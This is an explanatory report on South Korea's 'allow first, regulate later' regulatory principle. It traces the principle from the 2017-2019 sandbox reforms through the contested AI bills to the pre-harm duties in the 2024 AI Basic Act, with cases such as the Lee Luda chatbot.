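# South Korea's "allow first, regulate later" principle and the AI Basic Act

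## What "allow first, regulate later" means and how it entered Korean law

"Allow first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제, also translated "permit first, regulate later") is a principle of South Korean lawmaking under which companies may develop and sell a new technology by default, and the state adds restrictions later if the technology causes harm or clearly threatens to. The principle came out of a general reform of business regulation between 2017 and 2019. Legislators later wrote it into several bills on artificial intelligence. Civil society groups opposed its inclusion, as did the National Human Rights Commission of Korea, an independent state body that issues non-binding recommendations. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on AI, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act does not state the principle. It is harder to tell whether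 the Act follows the same approach without using the phrase, partly because people have used the phrase to mean several different things.

### Positive and negative regulation

Korean lawyers usually explain the principle by contrasting positive and negative regulation. Positive regulation allows a company to do only what the law lists or licenses, while negative regulation allows everything except what the law lists as forbidden or restricted. The administrative lawyer Kyun-Sung Park points out in *Directions towards the Improvement of Regulatory Legislation on New Technologies and Industries* (2020) that the difference matters most when the legislature is slow. A delay under positive regulation keeps a new product off the market, whereas under negative regulation the product stays on sale and may compromise safety or harm the environment in the meantime.

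Park also distinguishes two meanings of "negative". In a "negative list" system, the law allows whatever it does not list as prohibited. "Negative regulation", as he uses the term, means allowing new technologies first and regulating them afterwards. Other writers call the list itself negative regulation, so the two are easily confused. A list is a way of writing a statute and does not determine when regulation begins. A legislature can put a short, closed list of duties into force long before anyone sells the product.

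Suppose a firm has built an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Without the firm's knowledge, the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, so it ranks many parents who stayed home with small children below equally able candidates.

If the law requires a licence before sale, the firm submits its test results to an agency and waits. The agency may find the fault before it harms any applicant, or it may miss it. Either way, employers cannot use the tool until the agency decides, and the delay is the same whether the tool is fairer or less fair than their current methods.

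If the law permits the tool by default and leaves limits for later, the firm sells it on the day it is finished. A year on, rejected applicants complain, journalists look into it, and the state restricts such tools. The new rule protects the next applicants. The people whom the tool turned away in the first year have lost their chance at those jobs, and most of them probably never learn why. (General law on discrimination or personal data may still help some of them. Permission by default does not suspend the rest of the legal order.)

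Another regime combines permission by default with duties that apply before sale. The firm can again sell on the first day without anyone's approval, but the law already requires it to test the tool for bias, tell applicants that a machine ranks them, and have a person review rejections. A firm that skips the tests breaks the law on the day of sale, whether or not anyone has yet lost a job. The weakness is that nobody outside the firm has to check the tool before it is sold, so the duties are only about as effective as their enforcement.

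Whether a product may enter the market without approval is a separate question from whether its maker has duties before any harm occurs, but the Korean debate often merges them. A firm could be required to test its hiring tool in advance without needing a licence to sell it, so a defence of free market entry is not in itself an argument against testing. "Allow first" concerns market entry, while "regulate later", read strictly, concerns duties before harm and is the more contestable half of the principle.

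Park thinks that regulating first and permitting later would be ideal, but that legislatures mostly cannot manage it, because the risks of a new technology are uncertain and change as it develops, and rival countries and firms do not wait. He therefore argues that permission should come first, with minimal safety guarantees. But he warns that this can hurt industry as well as the public. If a product that entered the market without rules does damage, public opinion may turn, the legislature may ban or severely restrict the product, and those who have invested by then lose heavily. Rules made in advance at least let investors know what to expect. Park therefore rejects the unconditional slogan in favour of "step-by-step permission, step-by-step regulation". He argues that the legislature should legislate first where it can act promptly, and that where a technology is quite likely to cause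 serious and irreversible harm, its makers should prove it safe before anyone permits it.

### From the 2017 guideline to the general clause

The first statutory version of the principle took effect in February 2014, in a special act on information technology and its convergence with other industries (the ICT convergence act). Under Article 3(7), national and local governments were to allow new services in principle, provided that these broke no existing law. This proviso removed most of the article's effect, since existing law was usually what blocked new services. The act also created a temporary permit, but the ministry could grant one only if no other ministry had jurisdiction over the product, which was rarely the case. The lawyer 박 counts four such permits from 2015 to 2017 in *한국형 규제샌드박스 제도 도입경위 및 동향*, a 2019 column on the origins of Korea's regulatory sandbox. One went to a Bluetooth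 weighing scale and another to a service combining satellite television with the internet.

Two governments from rival parties then promoted the principle. Under President Park Geun-hye, a bill proposed zones free of certain regulations. Moon Jae-in strongly opposed it, but promoted a similar scheme after he became president. *규제혁신의 정치경제* (2025), a study of that reversal, attributes it to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a weak economy, market-minded economic officials and pragmatic policymakers around the president.

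The Moon government set out its policy on 19 October 2017 in a guideline for identifying rules on new industries that could move to negative regulation. The guideline used the term broadly to include the regulatory sandbox, which temporarily and conditionally exempts a new product from certain rules so that its maker can test it. Five bills followed in March 2018, largely modelled on a draft amendment of the ICT convergence act. The Assembly passed three, on ICT convergence, industrial convergence and special regional zones, on 20 September 2018, and a financial innovation law on 7 December. It passed the fifth, an amendment of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, on 28 March 2019.

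The amended ICT convergence act shows how the sector laws state the principle. The government promulgated it on 16 October 2018, and it took effect on 17 January 2019. According to *한국형 규제 샌드박스 3법 (2)* (2018), a client note by the law firm Shin & Kim, the new Article 3-2 allows businesses in principle to use new ICT convergence technologies and services as long as they do not endanger people's lives and safety, and requires national and local governments to try to bring their rules into line with that. This summary has an exception for danger in place of the old proviso about existing law.

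The Framework Act, which governs how public bodies make regulations in general, extended the principle beyond particular sectors. Its Article 5-2 applies to new products and services that use new technology in any industry. In *韓国版規制のサンドボックスに関する現状と課題*, a Japanese-language article of 2020, the legal scholar 金 paraphrases Article 5-2 as prescribing rules that list exhaustively the rights they restrict and the duties they impose, and allow everything else in principle. 金 calls this a change of paradigm from positive to comprehensive negative regulation. 金 describes the policy common to these laws as permission first unless a product harms life or safety or seriously harms the environment, but cites the sector laws, not Article 5-2, for those exceptions. All three laws that the Assembly passed in September 2018 contain the exception for life and safety, but only those on industrial convergence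 and regional zones contain the environmental one. The financial innovation law does not state the principle, which 金 attributes to the large effects of finance on the national economy.

An exhaustive list does not by itself settle whether a law can impose duties in advance. A statute on hiring tools could follow this drafting technique by naming three duties that apply at the moment of sale and leaving the firm free in every other respect. The heading "allow first, regulate later", however, suggests that duties should not come first.

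Park describes a related technique, the "flexible classification system", which lets a new product fit into an existing legal category. Korean motor vehicle law, for instance, defines two-wheeled vehicles to include others of similar structure, so a new kind of scooter can enter the market without a new statute. The product must then meet the category's existing conditions, which may not suit it. Legislators can also use general terms to define what they regulate, which leaves more to officials' judgement. Park warns that this makes the law less predictable and can lead to arbitrary interpretation and corruption.

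On 박's reading, the general clause has rather little force because the amendment consists only of declaratory provisions, which announce the principle and make public bodies responsible for revising their rules. It addresses the people who write regulations, so it does not directly help a firm that an older statute keeps off the market. Later events support this reading. In April 2026, seven years after the amendment, President Lee Jae Myung was still calling for advanced industries to move away from "the current positive regulation model", as *Lee* (2026), an editorial in The Financial News, put it.

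Critics objected to the five bills before they became law. On 22 August 2018, two legislators, the policy committee of the left-wing Justice Party and two civic groups held an emergency forum on the bills at the Assembly. The civic groups were the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice (경실련) and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The proceedings are 경실련's *문재인정부의 규제완화, 무엇이 문제인가?* ("What is wrong with the Moon government's deregulation?", 2018).

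### How exemptions and temporary permits work

The working parts of the reform are in the sector laws, which offer firms two main instruments.

A sandbox exemption is for a product that still needs testing. A firm may apply if the law provides no permit for its product, or if the existing standards are unclear or unreasonable for it. Shin & Kim give the example of a website that puts car owners in touch with scrapyards. The site is not a scrapyard itself, and the law on motor vehicles forbids brokering the scrapping of cars, so it has no permit to apply for. Such a firm applies to the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry, which later steered the AI bills) under the ICT convergence act. The ministry notifies the agencies concerned, which have 30 days to reply, not counting time the firm takes to supply missing material. A committee of officials and outside experts then considers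 how innovative the service is, how it would affect the market and users, whether it endangers life or safety, and how it protects personal data. If the committee agrees, the minister lifts some or all of the obstructing rules for up to two years, and may extend the period once. The firm operates under supervision and reports its results before the period ends. The minister can suspend the service if it threatens users' lives or safety.

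A temporary permit is for a product that is ready to sell but for which the law has no standards, or only unsuitable ones. After submitting evidence of safety, the firm may sell the product for two years, again with one extension, while the responsible ministry revises the law. It must apply for an ordinary permit as soon as the revised law allows. If the product injures a user, the firm must pay compensation unless it can prove that it acted without intent or negligence, and it must carry liability insurance or agree on another plan for compensation. An early version of the ICT bill would have held firms liable even with such proof. These time limits come from the original laws. The Asia Business Daily's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* (2025) reports that reviews will be shorter and periods of validity longer from 2026.

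박 defends the limits on constitutional grounds, arguing that without them an agency could permanently set aside an act of parliament by administrative decision. 金 notes that two of the sector laws come close to allowing this despite the limits. Under the industrial convergence and regional zone laws, a temporary permit that has already been extended remains valid until the government has revised the law, and 金 doubts that it then differs much from an ordinary permit.

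Lawyers disagree about whether any of this is negative regulation. Many say it is, because the product comes first and the legislation later. Park thinks it is more reasonable to see the sandbox as a way around obstacles created by positive regulation, and the details support his view. A firm needs approval before it can begin and must meet conditions from the first day. For example, when a committee let an electric kickboard into the sandbox in July 2019, it attached the same safety measures that the police demand. So the sandbox resembles licensing on both of the questions above. The change it makes is to let a prohibition be suspended temporarily for one applicant.

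The government considers the sandbox a success. *신기술이 빛을 보게 하다* (2022), its white paper on the first three years, credits the sandbox with 4.8 trillion won of investment and about 6,000 new jobs, and lists AI among the technologies firms tested. It is unclear how much of that investment would have happened without the sandbox.

Much AI software does not need the sandbox. A technology that no existing statute blocks can go on sale without it, as Park observes using Bitcoin as his example, and so could the hypothetical hiring tool unless some law prohibited it. Since such products could already enter the market largely freely, the remaining question was whether their makers should have duties in advance.

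### The approach in AI policy

The government began with voluntary standards. On 23 December 2020, the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution adopted the Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Ethical Standards, which set out three basic principles and ten requirements to apply throughout the development and use of AI. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, a history of Korean AI governance, Park, Cho and Lim (2024) find the standards' content conventional but their stated purpose unusual. The government wanted "a self-regulatory environment" that would not constrain research and industrial growth or unfairly burden firms pursuing legitimate profits. Park, Cho and Lim think that making industry growth a primary goal of standards for trustworthy AI indicated a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach, which has remained an undercurrent of Korean policy.

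Their phrase describes a policy tendency rather than the legal clause. They find the same promote-first character in a robot ethics charter that the government drafted in 2007, twelve years before Article 5-2 existed. Promoting an industry also goes further than allowing it, because the government spends money and builds infrastructure instead of just not interfering.

The approach soon faced a test when the start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old student, in the same month as the standards. Within weeks it had hundreds of thousands of users and was producing discriminatory remarks and disclosing personal data. ScatterLab withdrew it, and in April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission imposed fines and corrective measures. The penalties came after the launch, but ScatterLab had broken a duty that was already in force, which was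 to obtain people's consent before using their conversations. The commission could act because an older statute let companies enter the market freely but imposed duties on them in advance. Park and colleagues report that the scandal led the government to put more weight on trustworthy AI, though it still preferred self-regulation.

### How a bill becomes law

The National Assembly had to pass a statute to give AI its own binding rules, whether permissive or strict. Both its members and the government may introduce bills. Each bill goes to the standing committee for its field, where a subcommittee examines the text and often merges several bills on one subject. After the subcommittee approves a bill, the full committee votes on it, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee checks its wording and fit with other laws, and the whole Assembly must pass it in plenary session. The president then promulgates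 the bill or returns it for another vote. The government usually sets out the details later in an enforcement decree, which doesn't need a vote of the Assembly. The Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처) covers the procedure for such decrees separately from that for statutes in its manual, *법제업무편람* (2026).

Any bill the Assembly has not passed by the end of its four-year term lapses, and its supporters must start again in the next term. All six bills that Park and colleagues list from the term that ended in May 2020 lapsed. In the following term, the drafters of a 2022 bill on the AI industry took its permission clause directly from Article 5-2.

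## The clause in the AI bills and the dispute over it, 2021 to 2023

Members of the 21st National Assembly (30 May 2020 to 29 May 2024) introduced AI bills almost from the start of its term. A subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee later merged seven of them. 박소영 (2023) lists the seven bills and their sponsors in *인공지능의 공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식(FATE)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점*, a briefing for the National Assembly Research Service.

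| Introduced | Sponsor | Subject of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | AI research, industrial promotion and ethical responsibility |
| 3 September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Promotion of the AI industry |
| 29 October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | Basic act on AI technology |
| 1 July 2021 | Jung Pil-mo | Promotion of AI and a foundation of trust |
| 19 July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | Artificial intelligence |
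| 24 November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Algorithms and artificial intelligence |
| 7 December 2022 | Yoon Doo-hyun | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |

Of the seven bills, only Yoon Doo-hyun's clearly contained "allow first, regulate later". Park and colleagues treat the clause as new in that bill. They describe Lee Yong-bin's and Yoon Young-chan's bills at some length without mentioning a similar clause. They only list Lee Sang-min's and Jung Pil-mo's bills, so the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that those two bills left it out.

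Park and colleagues do describe two bills, which show how far apart legislators were by 2021. Lee Yong-bin's bill devoted nearly three-quarters of its text to developing and using AI. It required developers only to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, with no sanction if they did not. Yoon Young-chan's bill, four months later, imposed specific legal duties on developers and operators, gave users rights, and set up a committee to deliberate on high-risk AI, which included systems for hiring, credit rating, criminal investigation and border control.

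Yoon Doo-hyun's bill kept the high-risk category but paired it with the permissive principle. In a June 2023 client note on pending AI bills, Shin & Kim summarise the clause as allowing AI research and the launch of AI services first, and regulating only if a problem arises. Park and colleagues paraphrase it as preferring to permit the technology and deal with adverse effects later, rather than block it in advance. Since the wording came from Article 5-2, the clause presumably bound the public bodies that write regulations, not firms.

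Neither paraphrase specifies how serious a problem must be before the state can step in, or whether a credible threat is enough. If a threat is not enough, the state must wait until somebody has been hurt. The sector laws of 2018 made an exception for danger to life and safety, and a one-line summary could easily leave out a similar exception here.

A separate 2023 bill on AI accountability and regulation also referred to the principle, although it banned some kinds of AI outright and set criminal penalties for developing or using them. Park and colleagues find this combination odd. It is less odd if one reads the principle as being about market entry, since a negative list can include bans.

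### The February 2023 bill

On 13 February 2023, BSA (2023), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, told the committee and the science ministry in a written opinion that Yoon Doo-hyun's bill was expected to be the basis of the merged one. The subcommittee approved the merged bill the next day. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, call the vote sudden and say that the minutes show no substantial debate on the key issues. Their report comes from the Institute for Digital Rights and the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital rights group that campaigned against the bill. According to 박소영, the merged bill provided a legal basis for a national AI plan, for AI ethics principles and for "allow first, regulate later".

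BSA quotes the definition of high-risk-area AI in the 2022 bill. The term meant AI that might seriously affect people's lives, bodily safety or basic rights and that fell under one of seven headings:

- the supply of energy and drinking water
- the provision and use of health care
- medical devices
- the safe management of nuclear material and facilities
- the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
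- hiring, loan screening and other uses with a major effect on an individual's rights and duties
- other AI with a serious effect on safety, health or basic rights, as specified by presidential decree

A firm unsure whether its product belonged on the list could ask the science minister, who had to answer. Anyone offering a product or service that used such AI had to tell users this beforehand, for instance on a website or in the manual.

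Accounts differ on whether the 2022 bill required firms to do more than give notice. Shin & Kim list a second duty, to take measures to make AI in high-risk areas trustworthy. Park and colleagues say the bill required only notice and left trustworthiness to the government. BSA's letter fits their reading better, because it discusses how the final bill should divide responsibility between developers and deployers if it came to include a duty to take safety measures.

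The merged bill probably included something of the kind, since Park and colleagues report that industry objected to its stringent high-risk requirements. Chang and colleagues, however, say that it lacked provisions for controlling risks or making businesses responsible. These accounts are harder to reconcile because the original text was still not public when Park and colleagues completed their article in 2024. Most likely, the bill contained some duties but no penalties for breaking them. Chang and colleagues make roughly that complaint about a later bill whose content they consider much the same.

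The duty of notice also did not clearly extend beyond users to affected persons, meaning people on whom an AI system has effects whether or not they use it. The 2022 bill defined a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. In the earlier example of the firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, the user is most naturally the employer who buys the tool, so the firm could meet its duty by informing the employer. The applicants are affected persons, and the firm might not have to notify them.

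### The arguments for and against the clause

After the vote, civil society groups criticised the bill and asked the full committee not to take it up. They sent the committee an opinion paper, but the science ministry replied, on 26 April 2023. The groups then submitted a rebuttal. The ministry's reply fits Chang and colleagues' view that it effectively controlled the bill's content. Officials, industry bodies and campaigners also argued the matter outside this exchange.

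Supporters of a light approach cited uncertainty about AI. At a public seminar in October 2021, Park Yoon-gyu, who headed ICT policy at the science ministry, accepted that AI could reproduce and amplify social bias. But he wanted thorough public discussion before legislation, so that direct regulation would not hinder private ideas and industrial growth while the technology and its market remained uncertain, as Asia Economy's *"Are Algorithms Fair?" AI Legal System Public Seminar Held* reports. 박소영 also thought AI's development too hard to predict for the Assembly to write all the rules at once, but advised introducing controls in stages, including checking the source and quality of data and assessing and reducing risks. Because a legislature can phase in such duties before anyone is harmed, uncertainty is a good reason to start with few rules and revise them, but not obviously a reason to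 wait for harm.

Critics answered that organisations were already using AI to make decisions about people. Byoung-il Oh, president of Jinbonet, made this argument around the start of 2024 in an article for APC, an international association that campaigns for rights in the information society. Corruption scandals over recruitment at public institutions, and then the pandemic, had encouraged employers to adopt AI recruitment systems. According to Oh, institutions adopted them without properly checking their risks or performance, and had no data on either. According to SPC, a Korean software copyright association, nobody had told applicants how the AI interview scored them, so they advised one another to smile like the Joker no matter what.

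The evidence on policing was thinner at the time. Oh himself wrote that the use of AI by investigative agencies had not yet become controversial, and pointed to public spending on research into "smart policing". Chang and colleagues later reported, in 2025, that the police were developing and deploying crime prediction, intelligent CCTV and automated tracking. The critics had a stronger example in border control. The justice ministry and the science ministry had given a private company the facial recognition data of 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, to upgrade the airport immigration system. This was one of the projects that critics cited as a reason for stricter law, and the science ministry was also steering the AI bill.

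The critics' most important objection was that if the state regulates only when a problem arises, someone has to notice the problem, which is difficult with many AI systems. 박소영 explains that a machine-learning system can contain millions of interacting variables, which makes it hard to work out why it produced a result or who is responsible for an accident. Oh adds that no Korean law specifically obliged providers to check their data for bias beforehand or to keep records for tracing faults afterwards. An applicant whom a ranking tool marks down for a career break, for example, sees only a rejection. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Yeo-kyung Chang of the Institute for Digital Rights warns that AI is already testing citizens' rights, although the harms may still look fragmented. Fragmented harms are the most likely to go unregulated under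 a rule that requires evidence of harm first.

Two measures partly addressed this problem. The privacy commission and the labour ministry had issued guidance that employers should have staff review the AI's decision and explain the outcome if a rejected applicant asks. An amendment of the Personal Information Protection Act on 14 March 2023, a month after the subcommittee vote, also gave people a right to demand an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. These measures help an individual who suspects something, but they would not easily reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants. An employer who looks over the ranking before rejecting anyone could also argue that the decision was not fully automated.

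Competitiveness was another argument for the principle. Shin & Kim report a view within government that, with the United States and China ahead, laws centred on regulation might threaten Korea's "AI sovereignty". According to Oh, industry, sympathetic experts and the conservative press argued that the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, and that Korea need not hurry to do the same. Naver and Kakao, the country's largest internet companies, were building their own very large models, and public opinion strongly favoured them. Start-ups seem to have supported the principle too, as Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly* mentions a later survey of Korean AI start-ups by the start-up organisation DPA in which they did.

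Oh replied that the bill contained no remedy for people harmed by AI, who would bear the consequences of this policy. He could also point out that by the end of 2023 the American president had issued an executive order on AI and the EU had agreed on its AI Act, so Korea would not have been alone in regulating AI.

The competitiveness argument is mainly about the cost of complying with rules, and rules that cost firms little can apply early. BSA's letter warned legislators against accidentally hindering development and asked for a narrower definition of high risk, which would exclude payroll software at a power company. But BSA accepted the duty of notice for firms that deploy high-risk AI, and recommended impact assessments, in which an organisation examines its system for harmful bias and safety problems. So BSA, which represents a large part of the software industry, was not asking the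 state to wait until something went wrong before regulating.

Supporters could also argue that existing law already applied to AI. Oh agrees that the privacy and fair trade acts do. The Fair Trade Commission fined Naver in 2020 for manipulating its shopping search in favour of its own products, and in February 2023, the month of the subcommittee vote, it fined Kakao for manipulating the algorithm that assigns taxis. But these acts protect personal data and competition. According to another APC publication, no Korean law restricted AI bias that affects a group rather than a specific individual, and public bodies were using high-risk systems without legal rules to ensure due process or redress.

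### Lee Luda as a test of later correction

The chatbot Lee Luda illustrates what correction under existing law can do, although Park and colleagues do not use the case to judge the clause. ScatterLab had trained it on conversations collected through the company's other services. The chatbot chose its replies from a database of sentences that women in their twenties had written, and so disclosed personal data. According to Oh, its remarks included hate speech against women, people with disabilities, sexual minorities and Black people.

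The Personal Information Protection Commission took only about three months, from January 2021, to investigate and sanction ScatterLab. A 2020 rule lets companies process pseudonymised data without consent for scientific research. The commission found that the rule did not cover ScatterLab, because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations and because repeating whole sentences from them to the public was not scientific research.

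This was quick for a correction made after the fact, and it worked. ScatterLab scrapped the model, built a new one that composes its own sentences, and added a system to detect abuse. It reported that 99.78 per cent of the new model's output in beta tests was non-toxic, and relaunched the chatbot in October 2022. Park and colleagues add that the affair led other Korean technology companies to re-examine their practices.

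The correction came too late for the people whose private messages the chatbot had already repeated, and for users who had already seen its abusive replies. The sanctions concerned the use of personal data, and it is not clear that the commission could have done anything about the hate speech if ScatterLab had obtained proper consent. The correction was fast largely because hundreds of thousands of people could read what the chatbot wrote. Rejected job applicants cannot compare their results in that way, so a biased hiring tool might run for years before anyone had a case to bring.

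### The Human Rights Commission's recommendation

In 2020 the Human Rights Commission responded to an AI promotion bill from the previous Assembly by warning of discrimination and surveillance and calling for human rights provisions, according to Park Cheol-eung's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. On 11 May 2022 the Commission published its own guidelines on developing and using AI.

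On 21 August 2023, the National Human Rights Commission of Korea recommended to the Speaker of the National Assembly that legislators remove "allow first, regulate later" from the AI bill. It also recommended adding provisions to prevent and regulate human rights violations and discrimination, including human rights impact assessments. Park and colleagues, who date the underlying decision to July, cite the recommendation as an example of the criticism that the proposals aimed to prevent the risks of AI but tolerated them through later regulation or a lack of sanctions.

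Deleting the clause, as the recommendation proposed, would have removed a principle that officials could cite against new rules, but it would not have stopped anyone from selling an AI product. The proposed obligation to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it would have changed what firms do before any harm occurs. BSA had also asked for impact assessments, but as a flexible alternative to certifying AI systems. An assessment that a company designs for itself may differ greatly from one built around the rights of affected people.

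The recommendation was not binding, and Chang and colleagues say that the Assembly ignored it completely in its deliberations. The ministry eventually dropped the clause, but in 2023 the merged bill was stuck, with industry objecting to its high-risk requirements and civil society to its permissiveness. The groups began writing their own bill, and on 22 November 2023 they presented a draft to a wider circle of activists and experts.

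## How the clause was dropped and what the 2024 law says instead

The science ministry itself removed the "allow first, regulate later" clause when it revised the merged bill, some time before the 21st Assembly ended on 29 May 2024. The government's AI strategy of December 2019 had planned a roadmap of negative regulation for AI, with "allow first, regulate later" as its basic direction. According to Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the ministry had at first focused on keeping the principle in the bill as a declaratory provision.

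Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks the Act regulates too broadly, which is the opposite of the civic groups' criticism. In 2021 he advised the ministry not to copy the EU. Even so, he agrees with the groups about why the clause failed. It provoked a backlash from them, the Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and by then it was holding up the whole bill.

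The ministry said that it changed the bill to reflect civil society's views. Chang and colleagues reply that it merely deleted the clause and took up none of the demands for stronger duties on businesses. They add, citing the newspaper Hankyoreh, that the ministry told companies behind closed doors that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". That remark is not conclusive, because a ministry that wants to keep companies' support has a reason to play down its concessions. But the critics have the stronger argument even without it. The clause presumably bound only rule-makers, so the ministry could delete it without changing what any firm had to do.

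The ministry also had other priorities. Sangchul Park reports that officials informally implied that the bill's main purpose was to give policies promoting AI a legal basis, and that they accepted regulatory provisions as a political concession needed to pass it. In May 2024 the minister, Lee Jong-ho, warned that the chance to pass the bill would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month, and the ministry used the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May to press for a vote.

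Six civil society groups responded on the eve of the summit in their *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit*. The ministry had said it wanted to prevent abuses of AI such as deepfakes, but it defended the lack of a penalty clause by saying that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry". The groups called this contradictory and asked the next Assembly to start again. The bill lapsed a few days later.

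### The bills of the 22nd Assembly

Members of the new Assembly introduced AI bills as soon as it opened. Every member of the ruling People Power Party signed Jeong Jeom-sik's bill, which left the clause out, as the ministry had promised. Chang and colleagues regard the bill as effectively the government's own and found the rest of it little different from the February 2023 bill.

Two other bills brought the clause back. Four groups, including Jinbonet and the lawyers' association Minbyun, compared eleven pending bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, an opinion dated 31 October 2024. They found the clause in Article 11 of Kim Seong-won's bill and Article 14 of Kim Woo-young's. Kim Seong-won belonged to the ruling party and Kim Woo-young to the opposition, so the principle still had supporters on both sides.

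The two bills had little else in common. The groups list eight bills that required operators of high-risk AI to take measures to make it trustworthy, including Kim Woo-young's but not Kim Seong-won's. Kim Woo-young's bill was also the only one to define general-purpose models, and it would have required the firms behind high-risk ones to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. He evidently saw no conflict between "allow first, regulate later" and duties that apply from the start.

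The groups wrote, in one sentence near the end of their opinion, that they firmly opposed the clause's return and that legislators had already deleted it in the previous Assembly after civil society objected. Sangchul Park instead dates the removal to the 22nd Assembly's review of the bills. Both accounts can be right, because the ministry's revised draft never became law and the new committee had to decide again whether to include the clause in the merged text.

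Most of the opinion concerned what the bills would require of companies, starting with bans. Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill prohibited any AI systems, and it left the government to choose which ones by decree. Some people argued that AI was at too early a stage for bans. The groups answered that companies may resist a ban on a system they have already built, and that letting firms develop products the state may later forbid is bad for industry too. The second point is close to Kyun-Sung Park's warning about investors. It is a good argument when legislators already know what they will not tolerate, such as social scoring, but a weaker one when nobody can yet tell which systems will prove harmful.

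The groups doubted that businesses would feel any pressure to meet duties that nobody could enforce with penalties. The ministry held that penalties required social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions did not require it too.

They also questioned whom the bills protected. A diagnostic AI involves a developer, a hospital and a patient, and most of the bills did not make clear whether the hospital was a business operator or a user. Someone whom the police profile with AI may not even know about it. Only Hwang Hee's bill included rights to an explanation, to object and to refuse, but it gave them to "users", which might exclude a welfare applicant whom an agency assesses with AI.

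### From the hearing to the vote

The Assembly's science and ICT committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) describes it as the first significant discussion of AI law in the new Assembly. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, asked for a minimal set of standards. According to Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, he argued that companies cannot neglect safety because they depend on their customers' trust, and that regulation should target misuse, not the technology.

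Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the existing sandbox mainly relaxes rules on market entry and does little about laws that prohibit certain acts, such as using personal data without a legal basis. He proposed a sandbox for personal data and a rule letting developers train on copyrighted works without consent and compensate the owners afterwards. This goes further than "allow first" in the sense of free market entry, because it would also postpone a duty that developers must now meet in advance.

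Yoo Seung-ik of Handong University objected that the bills included too little about regulation. He wanted them to specify who had to comply, what they had to comply with, and where affected people could complain.

The bill then moved quickly, with only two subcommittee meetings before its approval, by Chang and colleagues' count. The meeting on 21 November lasted about five hours and also covered other disputed bills. There the ministry added an article letting it investigate AI businesses, saying it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that legislators accepted the article the same day with little discussion. An aide to one committee member complained that the state could now investigate companies whenever it liked. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of the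 four groups, doubted that one or two closed reviews were enough for a law of this kind. Some members' offices blamed their workload, since the committee had spent the previous three days on a confirmation hearing for the head of the public broadcaster KBS.

The full committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It combined nineteen bills, five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. While merging them, the committee replaced the term "high-risk" with "high-impact". The civic groups, who had failed to get their own draft introduced as a bill, submitted it as a petition on 3 December through the opposition member Kim Nam-geun.

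The Legislation and Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 17 December. The committee's chairman said the Assembly should enact the law first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* recounts that the plenary vote followed on 26 December, with overwhelming support from both parties even though President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and been impeached that month.

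### Duties that apply before harm

Most of the Act's regulatory provisions apply before or when a firm offers its product. The table lists the main ones and shows whether breaking them leads to a fine. It draws on Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

| Article | Main content | Fine for a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Basic principles, including an explanation for affected persons | No |
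| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Yes |
| 31(2) and (3) | Label AI-generated output, and clearly mark realistic fakes | Only if the firm ignores an order |
| 32 | For models above a set amount of training computation, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and report to the ministry | Only if the firm ignores an order |
| 33 | Review in advance whether a system is high-impact AI | No |
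| 34 | Take safety and trustworthiness measures for high-impact AI | Only if the firm ignores an order |
| 35 | Try to assess in advance how high-impact AI affects basic rights | No |
| 36 | For large foreign firms, appoint a representative in Korea | Yes |

These duties apply even if no one has been harmed. If "regulate later" means that firms should have no duties until a problem arises, the Act contradicts it.

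The Act places its heaviest duties on high-impact AI. It names ten areas in which a system can be high-impact and allows the government to add more by decree (translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The Act adds transport, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, and the assessment of school pupils to the list in Yoon Doo-hyun's 2022 bill. As in that bill, a system in a listed area counts as high-impact only if its effects may be serious.

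Under Article 33, the firm itself decides whether its system is high-impact. It may ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The Act sets no fine for skipping the review, and the ministry's power to investigate does not cover Article 33. However, a firm that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact will probably also fail to comply with Article 34, which the ministry can enforce.

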